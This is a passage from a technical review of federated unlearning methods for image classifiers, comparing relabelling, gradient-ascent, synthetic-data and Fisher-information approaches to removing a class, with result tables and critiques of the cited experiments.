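| Fine-tuning without the class | 17.2 / 90.1 | 49.0 / 76.6 | 30.5 / 91.2 | 0.1 / 92.6 |
| Channel pruning | 0 / 85.7 | 8.9 / 69.7 | 0 / 85.2 | 0 / 81.0 |
| FUCRT | 0 / 89.8 | 0 / 74.9 | 0 / 91.0 | 0 / 87.4 |

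FUCRT forgets the class completely on all four datasets and has higher retained accuracy than pruning on each. On CIFAR-10 it also scores 4.4 points above the retrained model, probably because it gives an already trained model extra training. Guo and colleagues credit the common prototypes, but fine-tuning, which also adds training and uses no prototypes, scores slightly higher still.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FUCRT needed 40 times fewer rounds than retraining. It needed 13.3 times fewer on Fashion-MNIST and 10.2 times fewer on EuroSAT. In the published version of the paper, Guo, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that FUCRT reduces unlearning time by 19% to 96%.

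With stronger skew (α = 0.1), FUCRT's accuracy on the retained classes falls noticeably, though it remains above that of retraining. Clients that hold only a few classes have little data for arranging the other classes.

### What happens without the alignment

Guo and colleagues also switched off parts of the method one at a time. This is the retained accuracy on the same skewed data:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | EuroSAT |
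|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.8% | 74.9% | 91.0% | 87.4% |
| Random destination | 89.2% | 74.6% | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| Without the global term | 89.8% | 74.8% | 89.8% | 83.4% |
| Without the local term | 20.9% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

The global term is designed to keep clients consistent with one another. Removing it barely changes the results on either CIFAR dataset and worsens them by 1 point on Fashion-MNIST and 4 points on EuroSAT. Removing the local term makes the results collapse on three datasets. Differences between clients can't be the only cause, because the collapse on Fashion-MNIST and EuroSAT is just as bad when every client has the same mixture of classes.

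Guo's supplement (2025) to the published version makes the collapse harder to explain. With the global weight at its usual 0.3 and the local weight at only 0.01, retained accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 is 89.7%. Either a trace of the local term is enough to prevent the collapse, or changes to the method between the two versions removed the problem. Accuracy is also 89.7% with both weights at 0.01, so giving every client the same replacement for the class seems to account for most of the result on CIFAR-10.

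None of these runs separately tests the effect of letting each client choose its own replacement for the class. The closest evidence comes from FUMD, a competing method in which each client trains its own "degradation model" from random initial parameters and the main model is pulled towards it. On skewed CIFAR-10, FUMD's retained accuracy was 2.8 points below retraining when one class was removed and 7.2 points below when three were removed. Guo and colleagues attribute this to growing differences between the clients' degradation models.

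### Removing several classes

FUCRT's advantage over retraining disappears as more classes go. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was zero in every case, and retained accuracy was:

| Classes removed | FUCRT, even split | Retrained, even split | FUCRT, skewed | Retrained, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |

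All the figures rise because a model with fewer classes has fewer chances to confuse them. FUCRT gains less than retraining does because it may move several forgotten classes into the same remaining class, forming one oversized group. When the classes to forget were cars, birds and cats, FUCRT moved both birds and cats into "dog".

### Disguised or removed?

A model that labels every car "truck" may have changed only the label it assigns to cars, since training on new labels doesn't force it to discard the features it used to recognise them. A model retrained without cars never had those features, and its mistakes on cars follow a different pattern.

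Guo and colleagues reply with two-dimensional maps of the networks' internal representations, which show cars merging with trucks in both the retrained model and FUCRT's. They also report that a membership inference attack succeeded about as often against FUCRT as against the retrained model, whether one class or three had been removed. With three removed, the attack's success rates against pruning and FUMD had moved away from its rate against the retrained model.

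The maps for three classes weaken this reply. The retrained model spreads birds and cats over several neighbouring classes, while FUCRT puts them all among the dogs. Anyone who knew this could probably tell the two models apart by showing them pictures of birds.

Guo's supplement adds a formal definition of forgetting, but it doesn't settle the matter either. A model satisfies the definition if each forgotten picture lies close to some picture of the destination class, the old label has a low probability, and predictions on the retained data stay close to the original model's. None of these conditions involves the retrained reference. The accompanying proof that the pictures converge assumes that their distance is at most a constant times the size of the gradient, which nearly assumes the result.

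Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) give a sharper test in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, using models trained on a single machine. They train a simple classifier to recognize pictures of trucks from the model's "truck" score alone, then apply it to cars. If the model was retrained without cars, the classifier labels 90.1% of the cars as trucks. If the model learned to forget cars from random labels, the classifier labels only 35.2% as trucks, which distinguishes this model from the retrained one. FedAF's labels also spread the probability over many classes without regard to similarity, so they would probably produce a similar difference.

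Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose replacement labels that imitate the retrained model's mistakes. They take the original model's probabilities for a picture, delete the forget class, rescale the rest to $\tilde p(y \mid x)$, and then shift weight towards similar classes:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \tilde p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_y}$$

Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the forget class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. Suppose for a picture of a car, $\tilde p$ is 0.5 for "truck", 0.3 for "aeroplane" and 0.2 for "cat", and the similarities are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the value they use throughout, the new label is 92% truck, 7% aeroplane and 1% cat.

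With these labels, which are designed to copy the retrained model's errors, the simple classifier mistakes 83.6% of cars for trucks, much closer to the retrained model. A stronger attack can still distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These labels would suit a federation well. The similarities come from the last layer of the original model, and every client can download the same copy of that model, so all clients would apply the same rule without voting or telling the server which classes they hold. FUCRT's labels are cruder because each picture gets a single class with full certainty.

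### Later methods

Direct comparisons with later work are scarce. The published version of FUCRT reports an average advantage in retained accuracy over the best competing methods of 2.96% on even splits and 3.78% on skewed ones, but FedAF is not among the eight baselines listed in Guo's supplement. *FedUP* (2026) tests class removal with α = 0.5 and compares its results with retraining and four other methods, but not with FedAF or FUCRT.

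Several newer methods avoid choosing a replacement. *NoT Federated Unlearning via Weight Negation* (Khalil, 2025) reverses the sign of some of the model's weights and then fine-tunes the model. Unlike FedAF and FUCRT, this method needs no pictures of the forget class. In *FedCARE*, one client computes the forgetting step alone, so clients cannot disagree about it.

*Unlearning Through Knowledge Overwriting* (Zhong, 2025) presents FUSED, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional modules, called adapters, to overwrite the class with knowledge from the retained data. The forgetting is reversible, so an operator who removes the wrong class can restore it. But this also means the adapters only disguise the class, and anyone who detaches them gets the original model back.

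Relabelling may work less well on realistic data than on simulated splits. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) found that relabelling hardly reduced overall accuracy but caused only limited forgetting. Setting parameters to zero caused more forgetting but harmed other clients, and accuracy on the class fell to 5.6% and 9.7% for two of them.

Teacher-based methods do better in *Lethe* (2026), a benchmark on medical images that allows five epochs of unlearning followed by five recovery rounds. Pruning and FedQUIT kept accuracy on the retained data close to that of retraining. FedQUIT trains on the original model's outputs with the true class's score lowered. Some methods that matched retraining in accuracy still left the forgotten class as a distinct cluster in the hidden layers.

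## Gradient ascent on the class, then recovery

Gradient ascent moves the parameters along the gradient, the opposite of training, and so raises the error. To remove trucks this way, each client $k$ that holds pictures of trucks downloads the model and takes several ascent steps on those pictures:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\,\nabla L_F^{k}(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_F^k$ is the client's error on its own truck pictures. The server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of truck pictures. Clients without any skip these rounds so that they do not weaken the correction. Ascent also damages the rest of the classifier, so the clients repair it in recovery rounds by training on the retained data.

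For gradient ascent, the clients need no replacement label or channel scores. But ascent has no natural stopping point and harms the other classes, and recovery can undo the removal.

### Why ascent does not stop by itself

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy error $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Training drives $p$ towards 1 and the error towards 0, which is its lower bound. Gradient ascent drives $p$ towards 0, so the error grows without limit.

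Let $z$ be the score from which the model computes $p$, the probability of "truck". The derivative of the error with respect to $z$ is $p - 1$, so gradient ascent lowers $z$ in proportion to $1 - p$. This push is weakest at the start, when $p$ is close to 1 for truck images, and strongest once $p$ has fallen close to 0.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, replace the error with one that has a lower limit, $-\log(1-p/2)$, and let the client minimise it. This also drives $p$ to 0, but the force on the score is now $p(1-p)/(2-p)$:

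| Probability of "truck" | Force, ordinary ascent | Force, bounded error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Both losses start with equally small gradients, but only the bounded error's gradient fades once the model has lost the class. Pan and colleagues blame an exploding gradient, because the slope of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. But the gradient with respect to the score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Still, the gradients of earlier layers also depend on the weights of later ones, which ascent can keep enlarging.

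FedOSD removes a departing client rather than a class. After the forgetting phase, accuracy for the remaining clients on CIFAR-10 was 60.2% with its bounded error and 22.4% with ordinary gradient ascent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with ordinary ascent was 1.4%, hardly better than guessing.

*Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier remedy, in which the departing client runs gradient ascent but its model must stay within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models. This reduced communication by a factor of 5 to 24 compared with retraining. The operator has to find a suitable distance by trial and error. The method is also poorly suited to class removal, because if every client has truck examples, the average of the other clients' models has learned trucks too.

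### Why the gradients conflict

Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the error on the forget class and $g_R$ the gradient of the error on the retained data. An ascent step $\eta g_F$ changes the retained error by approximately

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\, g_R\cdot g_F + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_F^{\top} H_R\, g_F$$

The product $g_R \cdot g_F$ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The matrix $H_R$ describes the curvature of the retained error.

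If training has converged, the gradient over all the data is zero, so the two parts cancel. With a tenth of the data in the forget class, $g_R = -g_F/9$. The first term is then negative, so a tiny ascent step slightly lowers the retained error. But the second term grows with the square of the distance, and it is positive wherever the retained error curves upwards, as it normally does around a trained model. After some steps, the retained gradient at the model's new position points the same way as $g_F$, and every further ascent step raises the retained error (a gradient conflict).

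Pan and colleagues counted how many clients' gradients conflicted with each ascent step in a federation of ten clients, each with a fifth of the classes. In two earlier ascent methods, each step conflicted on average with the gradients of between seven and eight of the nine remaining clients. On CIFAR-100, those clients' accuracy fell from 39.4% to about 9%.

The curvature is highest in the parameters that the retained classes depend on, so ascent does the most harm to classes that share features with the forget class. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, using a single machine and a model that sorts images into broad groups. Ascent on dogs lowered accuracy from 89% to 2% on dogs and from 95% to 17% on other mammals, but only from 93% to 76% on everything else. This is an extreme case because dogs and other mammals had the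 same label.

### Removing the conflicting component

The remedy is to subtract from the ascent direction the part that raises the retained error:

$$d = g_F - \frac{\max(0,\; g_F\cdot g_R)}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\, g_R$$

If the gradients do not conflict, the maximum is zero and the direction is unchanged. Otherwise, $d$ is perpendicular to $g_R$ and is the closest direction to $g_F$ that does not raise the retained error to first order.

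Take a model with two parameters, $g_F = (3, 1)$ and $g_R = (1, 2)$. Their product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and $\lVert g_R\rVert^2$ is also 5, so $d = (3,1) - (1,2) = (2,-1)$. With a step size of 0.1:

| Direction | Change in forget error | Change in retained error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, (3, 1) | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Projected, (2, −1) | +0.5 | 0 |

Protecting the retained classes halves the speed of forgetting here. The closer the forgotten class's gradient is in direction to the retained classes' gradient, the less of it remains after projection, and if the two are parallel, nothing remains. Similar classes are therefore slow to separate even with projection.

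The guarantee covers only small steps and only the data behind $g_R$. If $g_R$ is a single average gradient, a step can harm one class while improving the others. FedOSD therefore makes the step orthogonal to each remaining client's gradient, which is possible because a network has far more parameters than a federation has clients. On CIFAR-10, retained accuracy after forgetting was 60.2% with this constraint and 39.1% without it. When each step also had to improve the model for the remaining clients, forgetting was incomplete, and a trigger planted in the departing client's pictures still worked 33% of the time.

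In a data-parallel job, the workers average $g_F$ and $g_R$ in two separate all-reduces and then project, so all replicas take the same step. They should average before projecting because directions that don't conflict with each worker's own $g_R$ can still conflict with the overall $g_R$ once averaged.

A federation has to obtain $g_R$ from clients that may be offline. FedOSD needs all of these clients in every forgetting round. Karimian and colleagues instead alternate a phase of forgetting with a phase of training on retained data, and the server averages after each phase. They show why with an example of two well-separated classes and some mislabelled points near the boundary. Forgetting those points without training on retained data in between moved the whole boundary, and the later recovery amounted to retraining.

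### QuickDrop: ascent on a hundredth of the data

*QuickDrop* (Dhasade, Ding and colleagues, 2023) stops after a single round of ascent and uses neither a bounded error nor projection. It focuses on reducing the computation in each round by replacing the clients' images with a much smaller synthetic set.

Each client builds its set during the original training, with one synthetic picture for every hundred real ones in each class. It starts from randomly chosen real pictures. At every local step, it computes the gradient on a batch of real pictures, which it needs for training anyway, and a second gradient on a batch of synthetic ones. It then adjusts the pixels of the synthetic pictures to bring the second gradient closer to the first. Over the whole run, client $k$ approximately solves

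$$\min_{S_k}\; \sum_{t} \mathrm{dist}\big(\nabla L^{S_k}(\theta_t),\; \nabla L^{D_k}(\theta_t)\big)$$

where $S_k$ is the synthetic set, $D_k$ the real data, and $t$ runs over the client's training steps. The technique is known as gradient matching. The finished pictures need not be good enough to train a classifier from scratch. They only have to produce roughly the gradients that the real trucks would, so that ascent on them retraces the path of training backwards.

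When a removal request arrives, the clients that hold truck images perform one round of gradient ascent on their synthetic truck images. Two recovery rounds follow on synthetic images of the other classes, mixed with an equal number of real ones.

Dhasade and colleagues removed trucks from a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients with strong label skew (α = 0.1):

| | Retained accuracy after forgetting | Retained accuracy at the end | Forget accuracy at the end | Time |
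|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | | 74.95% | 0.81% | 7,240 s |
| Ascent on all real trucks | 48.69% | 74.83% | 1.03% | 1,047 s |
| Channel pruning | 11.58% | 73.96% | 0.09% | 1,015 s |
| QuickDrop | 37.68% | 70.48% | 0.85% | 16 s |

QuickDrop was 464 times as fast as retraining. Ordinary ascent, on real pictures, accounts for a factor of seven of that speedup, and the smaller dataset for the remaining factor of 67. But QuickDrop lost 4.5 points of retained accuracy that ordinary ascent kept. For an operator who removes one class a year, ordinary ascent is probably better, since it takes seventeen minutes and keeps full accuracy.

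In a federation of 100 clients that classified photographed house numbers, the speed-up was 327-fold, and accuracy on the retained classes was 84.96%, against 88.39% for retraining. Dhasade and colleagues also removed all ten CIFAR-10 classes one after another. Accuracy on each removed class stayed low while the clients restored accuracy on the remaining classes.

The synthetic pictures take up 1% as much space as the real data, and the real pictures mixed in for recovery take up another 1%. The method adds more to computing time than to storage. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching took 2,948 of the 5,360 seconds of training, so it roughly doubled the training time. Clients can also refine the pictures, which takes about as many gradient computations again and raised retained accuracy after a removal to 74.55%. Shrinking the synthetic set to a thousandth of the data lowered retained accuracy to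 54.69%.

As with sharding, the clients do all this work before anyone has asked for a removal. They also have to delete the synthetic trucks afterwards, because these began as real photographs and the model would relearn the class after a few rounds of ordinary training on them.

### FedCARE: invented pictures of the other classes

*FedCARE* uses synthetic pictures for a different purpose, to help compute the gradient on the retained classes. The one client that performs the ascent needs this gradient to project against, but under label skew its own data may lack most of those classes.

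The server therefore trains a generator, a small network that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. It has no real pictures to learn from, only the trained classifier, and minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv} + \lambda_{div} L_{div}$$

The first term is low when the classifier assigns the picture to the requested class. The second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise. The third penalises the generator for producing nearly the same picture from different random numbers.

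The removal then has three steps:

1. The server sends the generator to the chosen client, which produces pictures of every class except the forget class.
2. At each step, the client computes $g_F$ on a batch of its real forget-class pictures and $g_R$ on a batch of generated ones, projects, and moves the parameters.
3. All clients delete their examples of the class and begin recovery from this client's model.

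Because the corrected model becomes the new starting point, the server does not average it with uncorrected ones.

In *FedCARE*'s test of class removal, ten clients had trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the class to remove was frogs. Each cell gives forget accuracy, retained accuracy and time:

| | Skewed (α = 0.1) | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% / 83.96% / 8,587 s | 0% / 84.69% / 7,291 s |
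| FedCARE | 0% / 83.93% / 301 s | 0% / 83.34% / 281 s |
| FedOSD | 2.76% / 81.77% / 483 s | 3.54% / 82.77% / 477 s |
| Weight negation | 54.10% / 78.53% / 6,969 s | 33.90% / 85.83% / 6,144 s |

FedCARE was 26 to 29 times as fast as retraining, and the clients did about a tenth of the computation. The times include forgetting and recovery but not generator training, which happens once and also serves later requests. FedOSD was at a disadvantage because the test approximated class removal for it by removing clients.

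These results cover only the frog class of one dataset, and frogs are probably easy to remove, since none of the other nine classes is closely related to them. That limits the comparison, because in the medical benchmark *Lethe*, only hard removals revealed differences among the methods that preserved the model's performance.

Reusing the generator creates a problem like QuickDrop's leftover trucks. The server trained it using a classifier that could still recognize frogs, so it can probably still generate images that the classifier would have labeled as frogs. An operator who wants to remove the class should delete the generator and train a new one on the corrected model.

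### How recovery brings the class back

After the forgetting step, the model can learn to recognise the class again even though no client trains on it any more. In the two-parameter example, plain ascent moved the parameters by (0.3, 0.1), which raised the forget error by 1.0 and the retained error by 0.5. Recovery moves against $g_R$, and a step of (−0.1, −0.2) returns the retained error to its old value. The same step lowers the forget error by 0.5, which undoes half the forgetting even though recovery used only retained data.

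In a real network, the old parameters are nearby and are known to give low retained error, so recovery tends to move back toward them. Pan and colleagues observed this with a trigger planted in the departing client's pictures. Before unlearning, the trigger worked 75% of the time on CIFAR-10. Two ascent methods reduced this to 0%, but after recovery it worked about 60% of the time, even though none of the remaining clients had a picture with the trigger. During recovery, the model also moved closer to the old parameters.

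Recovery training on related classes can also bring back the removed class. Suppose ascent has made trucks unrecognisable mainly by damaging the features for wheels and metal surfaces. Training on cars rebuilds those features. The last layer may still have its old weights from wheels to "truck", and training on cars lowers the "truck" score only for pictures that look like cars.

Cheng and colleagues found that this happens even under projection. Their model had forgotten aquarium fish, and they repaired its accuracy on other fish while holding the average error on aquarium fish constant. Accuracy on the aquarium fish in the training data still rose from zero to about 19%. The pictures most like other fish became recognisable again, while the error on the rest grew and kept the average constant. They then penalised any change in the sorted list of errors, which constrained the whole distribution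 rather than just the average. This kept accuracy on aquarium fish at zero, but accuracy on new pictures of other fish was 78% instead of 87%.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect outside federated learning, where fine-tuning on harmless data that do not overlap with the forgotten examples brings them back. Pan and colleagues note that some improvement on forgotten data is harmless when a retrained model would show it too. This exception does not apply to class removal, because a model retrained without the truck class would not answer "truck".

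QuickDrop's only safeguard against relearning the class is to keep recovery short. This was enough in its own tests, where forget accuracy went from 0.82% after ascent to 0.85% after two recovery rounds. A federation that needs dozens of rounds to repair its model would have less reason to rely on this safeguard.

During recovery in FedOSD, each client removes the component of its gradient that would move the model towards the old parameters, then uploads the rest. In a test on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 2.4% of the time after recovery with this step and 34% without it.

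FedCARE is stricter. The clients freeze all layers except the last, so recovery can't rebuild features that ascent has destroyed. The server then filters the averaged update of the last layer:

$$\Delta w_{\text{safe}} = \Delta w - \max(0,\; \Delta w\cdot v)\, v$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 that points from the last layer after forgetting to the last layer before it. The evidence for the two parts again comes from removing a client with a planted trigger. After ordinary recovery the trigger worked 46% of the time, with the filter alone about a third of the time, and with frozen layers alone 21%. With both it never worked, and retained accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than after ordinary recovery.

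Freezing the earlier layers preserves any damage the ascent did to them, which also affects the retained classes. It therefore depends on the projection having prevented most of that damage. Both filters also need old parameters so that recovery can avoid moving back toward them. In FedOSD, every client has to keep the old model until recovery ends, while in FedCARE the server needs only the old model's last layer.

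Chen and colleagues slow down individual parameters instead of blocking a direction. They score each parameter from 0 to 1 for its importance to the forget class ($R_F$) and to the retained data ($R_R$), and during recovery they multiply its gradient by

$$(1+\beta_R R_R)\,(1-\beta_F R_F)$$

where $\beta_R$ and $\beta_F$ set the strength of the two effects. With $\beta_F = 1$, a parameter that scores 0.9 for trucks and 0 for everything else moves at a tenth of its normal speed. A parameter that matters to both trucks and cars gets a compromise. The clients have to compute the truck scores before they delete their trucks.

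## Correcting many dependent models at once

Inherited models, such as a hospital's own version of a shared classifier, still recognise trucks after the operator has corrected the original. Retraining them in turn is slow, because each can be retrained only after its parent has been corrected. Liu and colleagues developed Fisher Inheritance Unlearning (FIUn) to correct them all at once. In each affected model, it finds the last-layer weights that matter most to the forget class and shrinks them, with no further training.

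### Finding the models that know the class

Liu and colleagues' inheritance graph has a separate node for every version of a model, with arrows from each model to its descendants. Federated averaging sends parameters in a loop, but the graph contains no loops because every round adds new nodes. With 20 clients and 150 rounds, the graph has about 3,150 nodes, but only the versions that someone still keeps need correcting.

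The operator searches the graph breadth-first, checking all the direct descendants of the starting model, then all of theirs, and so on. On each branch, the search stops at the first model that clearly recognises the class. Liu and colleagues call this model a discovery node. The discovery nodes and all their descendants then need correcting. It remains undecided how well a model must recognise the class to count, so a model that correctly identifies 5% of trucks might or might not be a discovery node.

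In a federation with an even split, every client's model from the first round would be a discovery node. FIUn needs the discovery nodes' parameters, but most servers don't keep versions that early. An operator could start from the oldest surviving version, but the experiments don't test this.

Some models inherit the class by several routes. If model D averages models A and B, and B started from A, FIUn corrects D only once. An operator who works through the graph level by level would correct D twice, once after correcting A and again after correcting B.

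### Fisher information as a measure of importance

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the probabilities that a model gives to the correct labels. For weight $w_l$ and $n$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is the average squared derivative:

$$F_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i\mid x_i)}{\partial w_l}\right)^2$$

The full Fisher information matrix also has entries for pairs of weights, but FIUn uses only its diagonal, with one number per weight.

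The derivative is easy to calculate in the last layer. The earlier layers compute numbers $h_j$, called features, from the picture, and the last layer computes the score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum of these features. The derivative for the weight from feature $j$ to class $k$ is $(1-p_k)h_j$ if $k$ is the correct class and $-p_k h_j$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$.

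Suppose a model gives a picture of a truck a probability of 80% for "truck", 15% for "car" and 5% for "cat", and its wheel feature has the value 2. The squared derivative is 0.16 for the weight from wheels to "truck", 0.09 for the weight to "car" and 0.01 for the weight to "cat". The "car" weight looks fairly important for trucks because the model partly confuses the two classes, so the correction can affect similar classes.

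FIUn compares two sets of these numbers:

- $\hat F_l$ comes from a discovery node and its pictures of the forget class.
- $F_l$ comes from the model that needs correcting and all of that model's training data.

The owners of the discovery nodes have to share $\hat F$, but it is small. A ResNet-18 with 100 classes has 51,300 parameters in its last layer, so $\hat F$ takes up about 0.2 MB, compared with about 45 MB for the model.

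### The update rule

Liu and colleagues adapted their rule from Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method for correcting single models:

$$w_l \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\tau\,\dfrac{F_l}{\hat F_l},\; \eta\right) w_l & \text{if } \hat F_l / F_l > \gamma \\[2mm] w_l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ determines which weights shrink, $\tau$ scales the reduction, and $\eta$ caps the share of its value that a selected weight can keep. All the experiments use $\gamma = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$:

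| Importance ratio $\hat F_l/F_l$ | Share of the weight that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 2.5% |

At a ratio of 4, $\tau F_l/\hat F_l$ is 0.25, but the cap $\eta$ reduces this to 0.1. A cap of 0.1 makes the rule much harsher, because any weight slightly more important for the forget class than for the training data as a whole loses at least nine tenths of its value. Liu and colleagues, however, describe $\eta$ as ensuring minimal change.

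### Merging several sources

A model may have inherited trucks from one discovery node and ships from another. FIUn merges their importance values by taking the larger one for each weight. The following example has three weights:

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for trucks, first discovery node | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Importance for ships, second discovery node | 0.4 | 6 | 0.6 |
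| Larger value | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Importance for the model's own training data | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ratio | 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Share that remains | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Averaging the two sources would give weight B an importance of 3.5 and a ratio below 1, so B would stay unchanged and the model might still recognise ships. Taking the maximum instead shrinks a weight whenever at least one source alone would have put it above the threshold.

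Merging also prevents the same weight from being shrunk repeatedly. If five clients all had truck data and the operator applied five corrections with the same importance values one after another, a weight cut to a tenth each time would end up at a hundred-thousandth of its original value. The merged correction reduces it once, by the largest of the five reductions.

### Why the models do not have to wait for one another

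To retrain an inherited model properly, its owner must start from the corrected parameters of its parent. The parent's owner needs those of the grandparent, so the total time grows with the length of the chain. FIUn's rule uses only the model's own weights, its importance values and those of the discovery nodes, not the parent's corrected parameters. Once the owners of the discovery nodes have published $\hat F$, everyone else can therefore correct their models simultaneously.

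This works only if a weight has the same role in the inherited model as in the discovery node. That is plausible for a model that started from the discovery node's parameters and changed little. But if a hospital has retrained the hidden layers extensively, the feature that once responded to wheels may respond to something else, and FIUn would shrink the wrong weights. Liu and colleagues mention smaller models distilled from a larger one as a case of inheritance, but if the smaller model's last layer is a different size, its weights have no matching positions to compare.

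Liu and colleagues report that performance stayed consistent across models at increasing depth in a binary tree and in a chain where each model learned one more class than the last. But some of their other results get worse along the chain. When AlexNet, an early image classifier, learned CIFAR-100 with new classes added at each stage, retained accuracies in three successive models were 88%, 45% and 41% after removing ten classes, and 99%, 94% and 95% after removing one. FIUn doesn't require a corrected parent, but it may still work less well on distant descendants.

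### The data-parallel experiment

For data-parallel training, Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 at random into three parts and ran one sub-task on each. They then removed between one and ten of the 100 classes from three models. The ranges in the table cover these three models:

| Network | Classes removed | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | FIUn | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0% | 97.2–98.9% | 0.09–0.23 s | 30–31 s |
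| AlexNet | 4 | 0% | 90.4–94.6% | 0.10–0.23 s | 24 s |
| AlexNet | 10 | 0–11.1% | 76.2–91.5% | 0.10–0.24 s | 21–23 s |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 0% | 91.9–94.7% | 0.30–0.64 s | 32–33 s |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0–9.7% | 90.4–95.8% | 0.34–0.68 s | 22–24 s |

FIUn removes all recognition of a single class in a fraction of a second, and AlexNet loses at most about three points of accuracy on the retained classes. Removing ten classes lowers that accuracy to 76% in one AlexNet model.

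The forget accuracies for ten classes are either zero or close to 10%, and those near 10% may hide a complete failure on one class. A model would score about 10% if it still recognised one of the ten classes perfectly and none of the others, or if it labelled every picture from the ten classes as the same one of those classes. The first model's forget accuracy is 9.73% with both AlexNet and ResNet-18, which fits either explanation, because the share of one class in that model's data is the same for both networks. Liu and colleagues don't break the figure down by class. An operator who has to remove ten people from a face-recognition model should check each person separately.

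The three models in this experiment remain separate, with different parameters and accuracies after the correction. The results therefore apply to workers that keep their own models rather than to jobs that synchronise at every step.

### Federated results

In the federated test, Liu and colleagues divided the data into five parts, and each model inherited from earlier ones. They also used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each, and DenseNet-161, a much deeper network than AlexNet. These are the results for three successive models:

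| Network and data | Retained accuracy, 1 class removed | Retained accuracy, 10 classes removed | Forget accuracy, 10 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.4–97.1% | 71.3–89.4% | 9.3–10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 96.9–97.1% | 99.0–99.99% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161, TinyImageNet | 76.0–88.0% | 55.8–71.7% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 99.5–99.97% | 99.98–99.99% | 0% |

With one class removed, forget accuracy was zero for every network. The CIFAR-100 results were similar to those of the data-parallel test, so how the models depend on each other seems to matter less than which network is used.

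DenseNet-161 does much worse than the others. Its retained accuracy was above 99% before the correction, so removing one class out of 200 lowered it by 12 to 24 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the size of the last layer is responsible. That layer has 4.3 times as many parameters in DenseNet-161 as in ResNet-18, and 7.9 times as many in AlexNet as in ResNet-18. But AlexNet lost only about three points when one class was removed, despite its larger last layer. AlexNet was tested only on CIFAR-100 here and DenseNet-161 only on TinyImageNet, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the data.

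Retraining the three federated AlexNet models took a cumulative 30, 59 and 90 seconds, because each model had to wait for its parents. The data-parallel models didn't have to wait, and each took about 31 seconds. For the last federated model, FIUn took 0.13 seconds, making it almost 700 times faster than retraining. Only a factor of about three comes from not waiting for the parents, and the rest comes from not training at all. The waiting would matter much more in a chain of 50 models.

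### When models must forget different classes

Liu and colleagues also gave the models different lists of classes to forget, for instance classes 1 to 4 for one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 for another. The overlap between the lists ranged from 60% to none, and a model that inherited from several others had to forget every class on their lists.

Forget accuracy was at most 0.12% in all these tests, although the paper's text gives an average of 5.62%. Retained accuracy depended more on the network than on the overlap. In the federated test on CIFAR-100, it was between 89% and 99% for ResNet-18 and between 60% and 82% for AlexNet. In the federated test on TinyImageNet, it was between 78% and 97% for DenseNet-161.

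In a separate test with 15 classes, merging the importance values improved results for AlexNet and DenseNet-161 by an average of 88.54% over using them unmerged, but made little difference for ResNet-18. Merging was also 2.3 times as fast as handling the sources separately.

The times for the data-parallel half of the overlap tests are not reliable. DenseNet-161's retraining times on CIFAR-100 match those from the federated test on TinyImageNet to the hundredth of a second once 1,000 seconds are subtracted from the second model's time and 2,000 from the third's. Two of the four rows are enough to show the pattern:

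| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, TinyImageNet, 1 class | 999.41 s | 1,996.43 s | 2,997.64 s |
| Data-parallel, CIFAR-100, 60% overlap | 999.41 s | 996.43 s | 997.64 s |
| Federated, TinyImageNet, 4 classes | 1,004.64 s | 2,006.31 s | 3,006.14 s |
| Data-parallel, CIFAR-100, 40% overlap | 1,004.64 s | 1,006.31 s | 1,006.14 s |

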